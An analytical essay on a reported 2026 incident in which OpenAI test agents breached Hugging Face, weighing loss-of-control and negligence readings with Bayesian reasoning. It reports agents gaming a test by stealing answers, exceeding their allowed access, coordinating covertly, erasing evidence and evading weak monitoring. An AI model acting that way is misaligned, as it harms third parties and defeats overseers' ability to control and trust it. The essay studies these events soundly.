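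The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In August, OpenAI said the agents had also reached credentials for four accounts on four services, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

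Much more came out on 26 August, when OpenAI and two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. According to the business newsletter The Peak, the findings that most alarmed people in the industry were that the agents had organised a hierarchy and assigned tasks, knowingly broken OpenAI's rules, and erased evidence of their work. The agents had also gained full control over some of OpenAI's research systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out in the headline that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

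The last big disclosure came on 29 September, when The New York Times reported that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring months before the breach, and that the executives had ignored them.

### The loss-of-control reading

Within a day of OpenAI's admission, the press had published the argument that the breach showed a loss of control over AI. Shakeel Hashim, editor of Transformer, a publication about the politics of advanced AI, argued in the Guardian column *OpenAI’s rogue agents are a wake-up call* (2026) that we do not seem to have reliable ways to curb extremely powerful AI systems. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026) argued that AI is overtaking people at cybersecurity, so very few experts can properly understand a breach when one happens, a problem that is not limited to OpenAI.

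Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent it. If she is right, a more careful company would have been exposed too. Nobody knows how to train an agent so that it never tries to break out, but security specialists thought OpenAI had fallen short in cutting the test off from the internet, which is an older problem with better-known solutions.

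Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, told The Star in *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the breach was, in a sense, "GPT's first felony", because the agents had acted on their own initiative. A felony normally requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, so the comparison assumes that the agents had a guilty mind, which critics deny.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the fullest argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before the August reports. He began with the facts against his case. The agents were taking a hacking test, which naturally suggests hacking, and OpenAI had turned off some of their guardrails and might have botched the test environment. He also granted that the breach was not very surprising, since AI systems had cheated on tests for years and had recently become excellent hackers. Barry (2026),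 in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, used expert assessments and benchmarks to reach the same view of the agents' abilities.

None of this reassured Alexander. Some people had argued that the AI was only doing what it was told, and he replied that misalignment was always going to work like that. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers want from it. The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and follows its instruction by turning the whole world into paperclips, killing everyone.

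In recent years many people had come to think that language models made this story obsolete. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text learns to imitate people, so one playing a kind assistant will behave kindly. Alexander thinks this was true only of early chatbots, which answered one question at a time. Companies wanted agents that could finish long tasks, so they added a stage of reinforcement learning on coding, hacking or games. He expects this stage to produce something like goals: the model tries to complete its task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain abilities that would make it more successful in general. On Alexander's account, the Hugging Face agents were a large example of the same process that Facebook's negotiating chatbots had shown earlier on a small scale, when they feigned interest in worthless items.

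In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the breach the clearest warning shot so far. He rejected the idea that it was a publicity stunt and thought it a mistake to take comfort from the fact that neither OpenAI's agents nor those in similar breaches at Anthropic had yet done anything terrible. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw the breach as the first real-world loss-of-control scenario, and that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

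"Loss of control" can mean more than one thing, however. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) accepted that the agents had "gone rogue", but pointed out that they never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's similar distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. OpenAI lost control of what its agents were doing but probably kept the power to switch them off once it knew. After the August reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described the agents as a series of "civilizations", disputed even that. The Peak quotes him as writing that the public evidence was consistent with the agents having set up a lasting unauthorised presence inside OpenAI. He did not claim to have shown that this happened.

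### The negligence reading

Security specialists were quicker to ask why the agents had been able to get out. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science on 25 July that the failure was human, because people had designed a test that rewarded reaching an objective, deliberately relaxed some security controls, and underestimated how good the model would be at finding an unexpected route. He compared the agents to a dog sent after a ball with the gate left open. If the nearest ball is in the park, the dog will go there, and its owner would not say it had turned on him. Daniel Hulme, who runs an AI safety company, added that models have no intent and that the intent belongs to the people who train them.

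The experts in Scientific American were more specific about what OpenAI should have done. Stephen Casper, an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard, noted that the company had announced a new kind of monitoring, which evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions, and inferred that it had not had this before. Such monitoring is important for an agent that takes thousands of steps, because each step can look harmless on its own. Casper thinks it should be standard. Joshua Saxe, who co-founded a security start-up and used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said that OpenAI should probably have completely isolated the test from the outside world. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey thought that letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless".

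A ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews quotes Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist whose team helped develop the ExploitGym test. She said the test was designed to run in isolated environments with tightly restricted network access, though companies could substitute their own environments. The article concluded that one reasonable precaution would have prevented the breach, and that OpenAI may have overlooked it. Whether it did was uncertain, because OpenAI had not yet explained its set-up. Saxe also admitted that he did not know the details.

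Saxe also complicated the charge of negligence by saying that tests like this one were "totally normal" and that people in his field had run them for years. But the models had become strong enough for a badly contained test to reach real systems. On this view, OpenAI followed its field's usual practice after that practice had stopped being safe. That can still be negligent, especially for a company that knows better than anyone how fast its models are improving, but it is a different fault from ignoring a rule that everyone else obeys.

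Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, made remarks that supported both sides. According to Outlook Business, he told the Associated Press in July that the agents had shown the highest level of autonomy yet seen in an AI system used for cyber operations. In August he said of some of the other accounts the agents had reached that "the front door was left open", a remark The Next Web used to argue against panic. The two remarks are compatible, because an agent can pick a target without help and then find it poorly secured.

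The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, traced the fault further back, to the decision to let language models make an agent's plans. He considers this a particularly bad way to build AI systems, and contrasts it with Tesla's self-driving software, the protein-folding program AlphaFold and Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. His argument partly concedes the loss-of-control reading, because it locates the danger in the agents themselves as well as in a careless test, but he holds that the danger need not extend to all AI. This is not very reassuring while the largest companies are building the kind of agent he criticises, and the Uber crash shows that other ways of planning can fail too.

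### Is pursuing the given goal a defence?

Buckley and Woodward thought it was misleading to say the agents were rebelling, since they were trying to do well on the test OpenAI had set them. Alexander and Häggström thought the problem was precisely that the agents were trying to do well on the test. The two sides largely agreed about what the agents were trying to do, and disagreed mainly about what "the goal they were given" was.

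If the agents' goal was a high score, they pursued it faithfully. It is less clear whether they followed OpenAI's instructions. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that OpenAI had told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", which tells it to act like a hacker and, taken literally, might not rule out attacking Hugging Face. But the agents failed to do what OpenAI wanted from the exercise, which was to measure their skill at a set of problems. A score obtained with stolen answers can't measure that skill, so the agents would have defeated the purpose of the test even if they had harmed nobody.

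Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that breaking into someone else's systems was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. Any human security tester given the same instruction would have known that without being told.

Häggström tested Buckley's use of "rogue" on the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that destroys the world by pursuing the objective it was given. Because it never replaces that objective, it would not have gone rogue by Buckley's standard either. Häggström says Buckley may define the term as he likes, but then an AI that has not gone rogue can still be something to worry about. This argument succeeds against anyone who treats "it was only following its objective" as reassurance. It shows that the Hugging Face agents' obedience in this narrow sense is no evidence that they were safe, but it does not show that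 they were anywhere near as dangerous as the paperclip maximiser.

People who read the breach as a loss of control also have to define misalignment carefully. If it includes every unwanted result of following an objective, it covers most software bugs, as well as Uber's car, which held back from braking because its designers had programmed it to. The agents at Hugging Face differ from the car because nobody had programmed the steps they took. They worked out for themselves where the answers might be and kept going through a long series of obstacles.

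The comparison with a dog leaves out this kind of ingenuity. A dog's owner can check every gate in the garden. Another story in Scientific American quoted a comparison with the genie in *Aladdin*, who grants wishes so literally that they have to be worded exactly. Like the dog, the genie does as he is told, but his master would have to foresee every way in which a wish could go wrong. OpenAI's agents found a way out that OpenAI had not foreseen. Buckley concedes this in saying that people underestimated the model.

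For a test, the remedy can still be fairly simple, because a sufficiently isolated environment would have contained the agents whatever they were inclined to do. Isolation is less useful outside the laboratory, where customers want agents that can reach the internet. Products also come with guardrails that OpenAI had switched off for this test. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding sceptic about the abilities of language models, thought that these guardrails might have prevented the breach but were likely to be permeable, like all guardrails so far. He stressed that the agents had formed no goal of their own and complained that OpenAI "stacked the deck", but he still called the breach a wake-up call.

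It was unclear whether the agents knew they were doing something forbidden. Alexander said that OpenAI had not released the information that would settle the question, and pointed to a case at Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had come across the answers to a test it was taking, and a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words suggested that it was planning how to cover its tracks. Alexander took this as proof that a model can know it is breaking the rules and carry on. However, this evidence concerns another company's model and depends on the accuracy of the tool. He also mentioned a case that fits poorly with concealment, in which Mythos got onto the internet and then posted details of its exploit on public websites.

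The argument that OpenAI's agents were pursuing the goal they were given is a good answer to the claim that they had turned malicious, but a poor answer to the claim that they were misaligned, because misalignment doesn't require malice.

### How each side used the August reports

The reports of 26 August gave people who saw the breach as a loss of control most of the evidence they had lacked in July. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, now described over a thousand agents coordinating an attack that went undetected for days. It called this the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony if a human did it.

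DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, an opinion article by a former OpenAI safety employee, drew on findings that the agents had understood their behaviour was unsanctioned and had hidden evidence of cheating, and that none of the 1,200 had reported the others to OpenAI. The writer did not conclude that AI had become sentient, but thought that a system which behaved like this was no longer simply a tool. The concealment considerably weakens the literal-minded explanation, because an agent that hides what it is doing has in some sense registered that someone would object. Training can also teach a model to leave fewer traces without teaching it anything like guilt, but the people trying to monitor it would face much the same problem.

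On 11 September the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine best known for its Doomsday Clock, published the main reply, "Rogue AI didn't breach Hugging Face. Human decisions did", which drew on the same reports. Townhall, a conservative site hostile to new AI regulation, summarized it in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026). According to that summary, the Bulletin stressed that OpenAI had disabled safety restrictions on purpose and wanted to encourage the models to persist when the work became difficult. The Bulletin also said that about 93% of the activity involved tasks no AI model had solved before, and that the 1,200 agents were more like one model run 1,200 times than an army.

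The last point is correct but proves less than it seems to. Copies of one model share the same training, and these copies were in contact with one another, so 700 attackers are not 700 independent pieces of evidence that AI agents behave this way. Still, with so many attackers, it is hard to dismiss the attack as one freak run. The 500 or so that did not join in suggest that the tendency was far from universal, but they stayed silent, so OpenAI gained nothing from their restraint. The hard tasks were a feature of this test, but they are also the tasks that companies most want agents to persist with.

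The two sides also disagreed about what OpenAI's staff knew. 80,000 Hours wrote that the attack went undetected, while Townhall wrote that engineers had recognised that a model was exploiting a weakness and had chosen not to intervene. Both can be true, because staff could have seen an agent misbehave inside the test without realising that others had reached Hugging Face. This fits the former employee's claim that OpenAI failed to respond adequately to three separate warnings. Such a failure is worse for the company than not noticing the attack would have been. It is also a problem for Toner's view that nobody knows how to prevent such incidents, since stopping a test might have prevented the worst of this one.

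Townhall also said that the decisive failures were human and that AI "remains a tool". The first claim has good support, but the second does not follow from it. A company can make a reckless decision about a system that is dangerous because it acts without instructions.

The limited scope of the independent investigation also skewed the evidence. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, points out that METR's report did not address how effective the safeguards were, how far the security compromise extended, or how well OpenAI had investigated itself. The former safety employee blamed OpenAI for limiting the inquiry. As a result, outsiders had independent evidence about what the agents did, which the loss-of-control reading relies on, but had to rely mostly on OpenAI for evidence about its own conduct. OpenAI's account was still frank enough that Washenko (2026),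 in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, presented it on the technology site Engadget as a list of the company's failures.

### The ignored warnings

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman in the New York Times of 29 September, reported that two employees had written in emails that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. Independent researchers, who had found flaws that let them read staff messages, also said the company had initially disregarded them.

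The employees' warnings are the strongest single piece of evidence for negligence, because they show foresight. The employees had warned about monitoring during tests, which then failed, and managers had put the schedule first. Uber had also cut back on monitoring its test cars before the crash in Tempe. The evidence still warrants some caution, because the employees are anonymous and any large company receives warnings that come to nothing. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Frenkel and colleagues that the company took security concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster".

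Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, told the same reporters that the breach was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have had very bad security. He also blamed "sloppy model training practices" for giving the models this tendency, and thought other AI companies were not much better. If he is right about the training, negligence was a cause of both the misalignment and the escape, so it makes little sense to choose between the two readings.

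Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, expected the report to be the main exhibit in any lawsuit. He compared the affair to the Ford Pinto scandal of the 1970s, in which Ford was accused of having known that the car's fuel tank was dangerous. He wrote that the so-called rogue agents "actually do what they are programmed to do". This is a fair claim about responsibility but a loose description of the technology, since OpenAI's engineers did not program the attack, which came from agents they had trained to succeed.

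### Was the first reaction panic?

On 25 October the journalist Eoin Higgins argued that the first reactions had been panic, and that reporters and researchers had uncritically accepted a story about powerful agents that suited the AI industry. He said later work had shown that the agents were not so much hacking as following a logical path to an outside server, because OpenAI had not properly restricted them.

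Some of the July coverage supports his view. In a post of 27 July, Cal Newport collected examples from the Wall Street Journal, which had called the breach "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares", and the Associated Press, which had joked that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, "did warn us". Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, quoted a headline saying that humanity was no longer in control of its most awesome creation. In the Free Press, McGee (2026), in *Here Comes ‘Death by AI’*, moved from the theft of some test answers to the prospect of agents that would eliminate people who got in their way. All this coverage relied on a company's account that Marcus described at the time as "still very incomplete". OpenAI did not discourage the excitement. Higgins quotes one of its engineering leads, Michael Dalton, who told a security conference some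 weeks later that the breach was a "watershed moment for computer security".

But some of the July commentary was calmer. Cluley quoted the headlines to ask whether they were justified, and Buckley's objections appeared four days after OpenAI's admission. By 29 July, the legal scholar Kate Klonick was warning in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that self-serving hype would steer regulators towards the wrong fixes. Even Alexander, whose conclusion was as grave as anyone's, opened with the mitigating factors.

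The panic does not seem to have come mainly from trusting the industry, since Toner and Soares are among its critics. The August findings were also more troubling than the July reports in most respects, with hundreds of agents, hidden evidence and compromised systems inside OpenAI. The early reaction may therefore have underestimated the event, even if it was hasty.

Higgins is less convincing about the agents' behaviour. He writes that they coordinated and left documentation as instructed, which is hard to reconcile with the findings that they knowingly broke rules and erased evidence. He rightly stresses that METR's scope was limited, but that is more a reason not to read anything into the lack of findings about the safeguards than a reason to doubt its account of the agents. His contrast between hacking and poor restriction also fails, because a break-in is still hacking when poor restrictions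 made it possible.

The dates in his own article also weaken his warning against stories that spring up before more facts are known, because several of his most striking examples came after the main facts were out. The comment about "a whole emergent AI society" appeared on 26 August, the day of the reports, and a TIME writer's warning about AI forming its own societies followed on 10 September. Those writers had hundreds of pages of new detail, or at least reporters' summaries of it, so their mistake, if they made one, was in how they interpreted it.

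## What can a single accident show about AI risk?

An accident can be strong evidence for one claim about AI and almost no evidence for another. The breach of Hugging Face bears on at least five claims: that AI agents can break into a real company's systems, that they tend to do so when it helps with a task, that OpenAI cannot contain them, that nobody can, and that AI could one day destroy humanity. Because the breach was one event at one company, it is weaker evidence for each successive claim, which covers more situations, more companies or more of the future than the one before.

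### From ability to extinction

An accident most easily shows what a model is able to do, because one success is enough. Barry counts at least three previously unknown security flaws that the agents used to get from OpenAI's test into Hugging Face's servers. Specialists learned less from this than the headlines suggested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a corporate network, which the institute thought would take human experts several working days. Irregular, an organisation that evaluates hacking skills, had seen the same model discover new flaws in widely used software. Marcus treats the breach as an upper limit on what the models would do with their guardrails on.

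A single case is a poor guide to a tendency, which is a matter of how often agents do something and in what circumstances. OpenAI said that its models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the number of recovered agent actions at about 17,600, but they all belong to one campaign and so amount to one case. A separate case is more informative than more actions from the same campaign. Barry mentions that the UK institute once gave a model an impossible hacking challenge by mistake, and the model tried to get into the system that was running the test. Peculiarities of OpenAI's set-up cannot explain that. An estimate of frequency would also need the number of other tests that passed without trouble, and neither case provides it.

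The breach proves that the safeguards OpenAI had in July did not contain these agents. The claim that OpenAI could not have contained them is stronger, and the warnings its executives ignored count against that claim, since the company had not tried everything its own staff wanted. It is harder still to establish whether anyone could have contained them. A failure by a company that left out precautions is weak evidence about the best that people can do, just as an illness in a patient who skipped a vaccine is little evidence that the vaccine fails. A failure by a company that took every known precaution would be much more worrying.

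The claim about extinction needs several further premises. Much more capable systems would have to arrive, keep the tendency to break rules, gain the means to kill on a global scale, and do so before anyone stopped them. The breach gives some support to the premise about the tendency but has little bearing on the others.

### How far should one accident move a reader?

Probability theory has a rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, known as Bayes' rule:

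posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives a hypothesis over its rival before the accident, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the accident if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that nobody can reliably contain advanced AI agents. In odds, that is 1 to 4. If the reader thinks the accident twice as likely when the hypothesis is true, the odds become 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. The result depends heavily on the ratio and, when there are several accidents, on whether they have a common cause:

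| What happens, starting from 20% | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One accident with a ratio of 2 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| One accident with a ratio of 1.1 | 1.1 to 4 | about 22% |
| Three independent accidents, each with a ratio of 2 | 8 to 4 | 67% |
| Three accidents that all share one cause | about 2 to 4 | about 33% |

The calculation does not depend on how shocking an accident is. A reader who blames the test should choose a ratio close to 1, because a badly isolated test full of expert hackers would probably leak whether or not a careful company could have contained them. A reader who thinks ordinary carelessness could not have caused such a breach should choose a higher ratio. Nobody can measure the ratio for an event like this, but the rule is still useful because it makes people ask how likely the event would have been if they were wrong.

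Years without an accident should also count as evidence. Suppose such an accident has a 60% chance of happening in a given year if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false, which gives a ratio of 2. A year without one is then 40% likely if the hypothesis is true and 70% likely if it is false, so the reader who began at 20% should drop to 12.5%. Someone who becomes more worried after every accident but never less worried after a quiet year is using accidents to illustrate a belief rather than to test it.

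The same arithmetic shows that an accident can be much weaker evidence that AI could destroy humanity than that AI agents have a strong tendency to break rules. Suppose agents are 90% likely to have this tendency if AI could destroy humanity, and 70% likely to have it if AI could not, since software can behave badly without being able to kill everyone. Suppose also that the accident is 60% likely if agents have the tendency and 30% likely if they don't, and that it bears on whether AI could destroy humanity only through the tendency. The probability of the accident is then 57% if AI could destroy humanity (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3) and 51% if it could not (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3). The accident is twice as likely if agents have the tendency than if they don't, but only about 1.1 times as likely if AI could destroy humanity than if it could not. A reader who gave a 20% chance that AI could destroy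 humanity would therefore raise it only to about 22%.

In the table, the gap between 67% and 33% comes entirely from whether the accidents are independent. In the months after the breach, other misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents became public. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mentions agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and agents that attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. Multiplying by 2 for each case would be a mistake, because one company trained and monitored all these agents, so the same flaw in its training or safeguards may have caused every case. The incidents at Anthropic are more informative because they come from a different company, but they are not fully independent, since the two firms train their agents in similar ways and race each other to release them.

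### Accidents that nobody hears about

The public does not observe accidents. It observes the accidents that somebody discloses, and this changes the calculation:

probability of hearing of an accident = probability that it happens × probability that someone discloses it

Suppose serious accidents are twice as common if agents are hard to control, but companies in that situation disclose only half as large a share of them because they have more to hide. News of an accident is then equally likely whether or not agents are hard to control (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. A long period without reported accidents is reassuring if companies would disclose nearly all of them, but it is close to worthless as evidence if they would disclose almost none.

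The public learned of the Hugging Face breach partly because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI did. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, thinks the public was lucky to find out, and that OpenAI probably felt forced to admit its part. This is a guess about OpenAI's motives, but it fits the order of events. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, they might have left unnoticed, and the public would not have known about the accident.

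A fall in accident reports can mean that an organisation has become less safe. Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, studied anomalies on two decades of unmanned NASA flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when it put safety ahead of other goals. If AI companies behave in the same way, ranking them by reported accidents would penalise the firms that look hardest for trouble and report it most openly. The effect could well be stronger in a commercial laboratory, because NASA is a public agency with no competitors.

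### Predictions that people remember

After an accident, people turn to whoever predicted it. They seldom ask how many other predictions made at the time failed. If a hundred commentators each make a vague forecast with a 5% chance of coming true by luck, about five will be right, and those five will look far-sighted even if they understood no more than the others.

A prediction deserves more credit if its author wrote it down before the event, made it specific enough to risk being wrong, and has a public record that includes failed predictions. "AI will one day do something alarming" deserves little credit because it was always going to come true. The tests of hacking skill that Barry cites do well by these criteria. Their scores were published before the breach, and a model that could not find new flaws would have scored badly. Barry, who wrote the day after OpenAI's admission, concedes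 that the exact details of the attack would have been hard to predict. He treats the models' choice to cheat by attacking a real company as a separate matter, and a test of skill cannot predict that choice.

### Why near misses can reassure people

Accidents can also mislead when little goes wrong, because people may take the lucky outcome as proof that the danger was small. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University began testing this in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008). They asked students, and also NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on which version a participant read. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed. Only chance had prevented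 a failure in the near miss, so participants were in effect giving the manager credit for luck.

Dillon and Tinsley then looked at whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data about failures and added a final paragraph about near misses for one group only. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so reasonable updating on the earlier escapes did not explain the choice well. Similarly, a reader might worry less about an AI catastrophe with each accident that ends harmlessly, while still giving the same figure for its probability.

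Expertise seems to offer little protection against misreading a near miss. Newswise reports that in later studies of floods and hurricanes, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) consider the resulting fall in perceived risk inappropriate, because luck had prevented the disaster.

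Near misses can make people complacent or prompt them to act. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied when they do each, using scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. The effect depends on how people interpret the event. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks, according to the summary quoted by Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. The researchers explain on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk site, that some near misses make a system look vulnerable and others make it look resilient, and that people can interpret almost any near miss either way. For example, if a tree happens to shield a house from a mudslide, the owner may feel well protected or may realize that the house had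 only one tree to protect it.

Studies outside this group have had mixed results. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on Irish agricultural students, cites some studies in which farmers became more cautious after a close call and others in which they became less cautious. Some evidence also suggests that the caution wears off. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a study of aftershock warnings after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, in which residents who had little damage from the first shock tended to expect little from later ones. None of these studies concerned AI, and many of the experiments used hypothetical scenarios, so they cannot be used to predict how people will respond the next time an AI agent escapes. They do show that a calm public reaction to a near miss is poor evidence that the risk was small.

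The AI accidents in this argument also fit the researchers' definition of a near miss only in part. Tinsley and her colleagues use the term for good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes last-minute rescues. Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack through skill, and people can fairly count that in favour of the company's defences. It was more a matter of luck that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, which did not require damaging anything.

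Tinsley has since argued that many man-made disasters, and perhaps most, follow near misses that organisations could have learned from. This is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it doesn't mean that a near miss is likely to be followed by a disaster. Investigators who work backwards from a disaster will nearly always find earlier warnings. To learn how often warnings lead to disasters, they would have to start from the warnings, including the many that no disaster followed.

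### Warnings that never count

Gwern thinks complacency about AI accidents could go on indefinitely. People who doubt that AI is dangerous often say they will take the risk seriously once there is a warning shot. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so the doubter can always call it a minor bug and wait for a more convincing one. Gwern considers this standard circular, since it amounts to saying "I will be convinced of a risk by an event which convinces me". An AI's early attempts at deception will also look clumsy. Adults laugh when a small child threatens to kill them because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people, and Gwern points out that nobody knows whether AI will turn out that way.

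His main comparison is the Cold War. Commanders came close to launching nuclear weapons several times, yet some people conclude that full nuclear war was never likely because no city has suffered a nuclear attack since the Second World War. If the chance of nuclear war were 10% a year, the world would have had only about a 1 in 4,600 chance of getting through eighty years without one. If it were 1% a year, the chance would be about 45%. The long peace is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk of 10% but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1%, and at 1% a year a war in the next eighty years is more likely than not. The record gives some reason for comfort, but it cannot rule out a risk that anyone would find intolerable, and the much shorter record of AI agents rules out even less.

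Gwern's argument can also protect the belief that AI is dangerous from contrary evidence. If accidents confirm the danger, and harmless outcomes only show that people have been lucky, no outcome could count against it. It is fair to ask doubters to say in advance which accident would convince them, and believers to say how many uneventful years, with how many agents in use, would reassure them.

### Does the breach refute "normal technology"?

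Stephen Casper, the Harvard researcher who criticised OpenAI's monitoring, has said that the breach refutes the view of AI as "normal technology". That is a much stronger claim than saying the breach counts against the view. Under Bayes' rule, an event refutes a hypothesis only if the event would have been nearly impossible had the hypothesis been true.

The view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. According to 4o4 AI, they later wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, and that they had added "normal" to oppose the idea that AI is exceptional among technologies. In the essay, they describe present AI as a tool, predict that its transformative effects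 on the economy and society will take decades, and recommend making society more resilient instead of taking drastic measures against a superintelligence. They say that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires no technical breakthrough.

The breach is hardest to reconcile with what Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says about power. Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable AI will become more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions decide how much power an AI gets. OpenAI's agents used their own skill to gain access that no institution had given them. This power was small and temporary, but it came from capability, which the essay had played down as a route to power.

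Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the breach exposed errors in some of their assumptions but supports their broader view that AI's dangers will emerge gradually enough for society to respond. They admit that they had paid too little attention to accidents during the development and testing of models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. On these points the breach was good evidence, because it contradicted what they had believed.

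Their claim that the breach supports the idea of gradual danger is weaker. They point out that the agents' misbehaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. But we only know about the misbehaving agents that were caught. If others had hidden their traces well, the record would look just as reassuring. Many people on the other side had also expected misbehaviour to come to light early, so the breach cannot do much to decide between the two views. Gwern, writing well before the breach, mentions the argument that weak models would try and fail many times before any became dangerous.

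The people who worry most about loss of control can also claim a correct prediction. They had long said that agents trained to complete tasks would break rules to do it, and these agents did. However, a security engineer who didn't share that view would also have expected trouble from agents that were skilled at hacking and were run without guardrails in a poorly sealed environment. Gwern's forecast that people would dismiss the early warnings has been partly right. Some did treat the breach as an ordinary security failure, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe the public reaction as fierce, even though the harm was relatively small.

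An attack lasting a few days can hardly test the essay's most distinctive prediction, that AI will take decades to transform society. 4o4 AI reports that after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that a single product could change readers' views about the whole course of AI. The same caution applies to a single accident. Casper's verdict is fair for the assumption that AI companies would take basic precautions, which Narayanan and Kapoor have given up, but it is too strong for their view as a whole.

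### Kaplan's case that the breach says little about extinction

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur and author who teaches at Stanford, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor in separating the breach from any larger danger. In an interview with the political writer Yascha Mounk, he said he could not categorically rule out AI wiping out humanity, but put the risk on a par with aliens landing tomorrow. He considers biological warfare, and possibly nuclear war, to be real existential risks, but regards existential risk from AI as an invention of films and science fiction.

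Kaplan does not think that AI is harmless or weak. He has suggested that something like artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) may already exist, and he wants companies to test their products properly, just as toymakers must make sure that children cannot choke on their toys. In his opinion, the agents did not break out of anything. He calls the breach a "total failure of the test environment", and the words that come to his mind are "incompetence and negligence". He does not object to OpenAI disabling its safety controls for a test, which he compares to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens.

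If this account is right, the breach would have been about equally likely whether or not AI could ever destroy humanity, so it should barely change a reader's estimate of that risk. The extinction calculation above gives nearly the same result even for someone who believes that the agents had a real tendency to break rules, so Kaplan's case is strong on this narrow point.

Parts of Kaplan's account of the breach are less convincing. He calls it ridiculous to say that the agents collaborated when they were not supposed to, but he accepts that OpenAI had not meant them to communicate, and METR found that they had divided tasks among themselves. He also stresses, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists did, that the agents were copies of one program. Copies that coordinate can still do things that a single copy could not.

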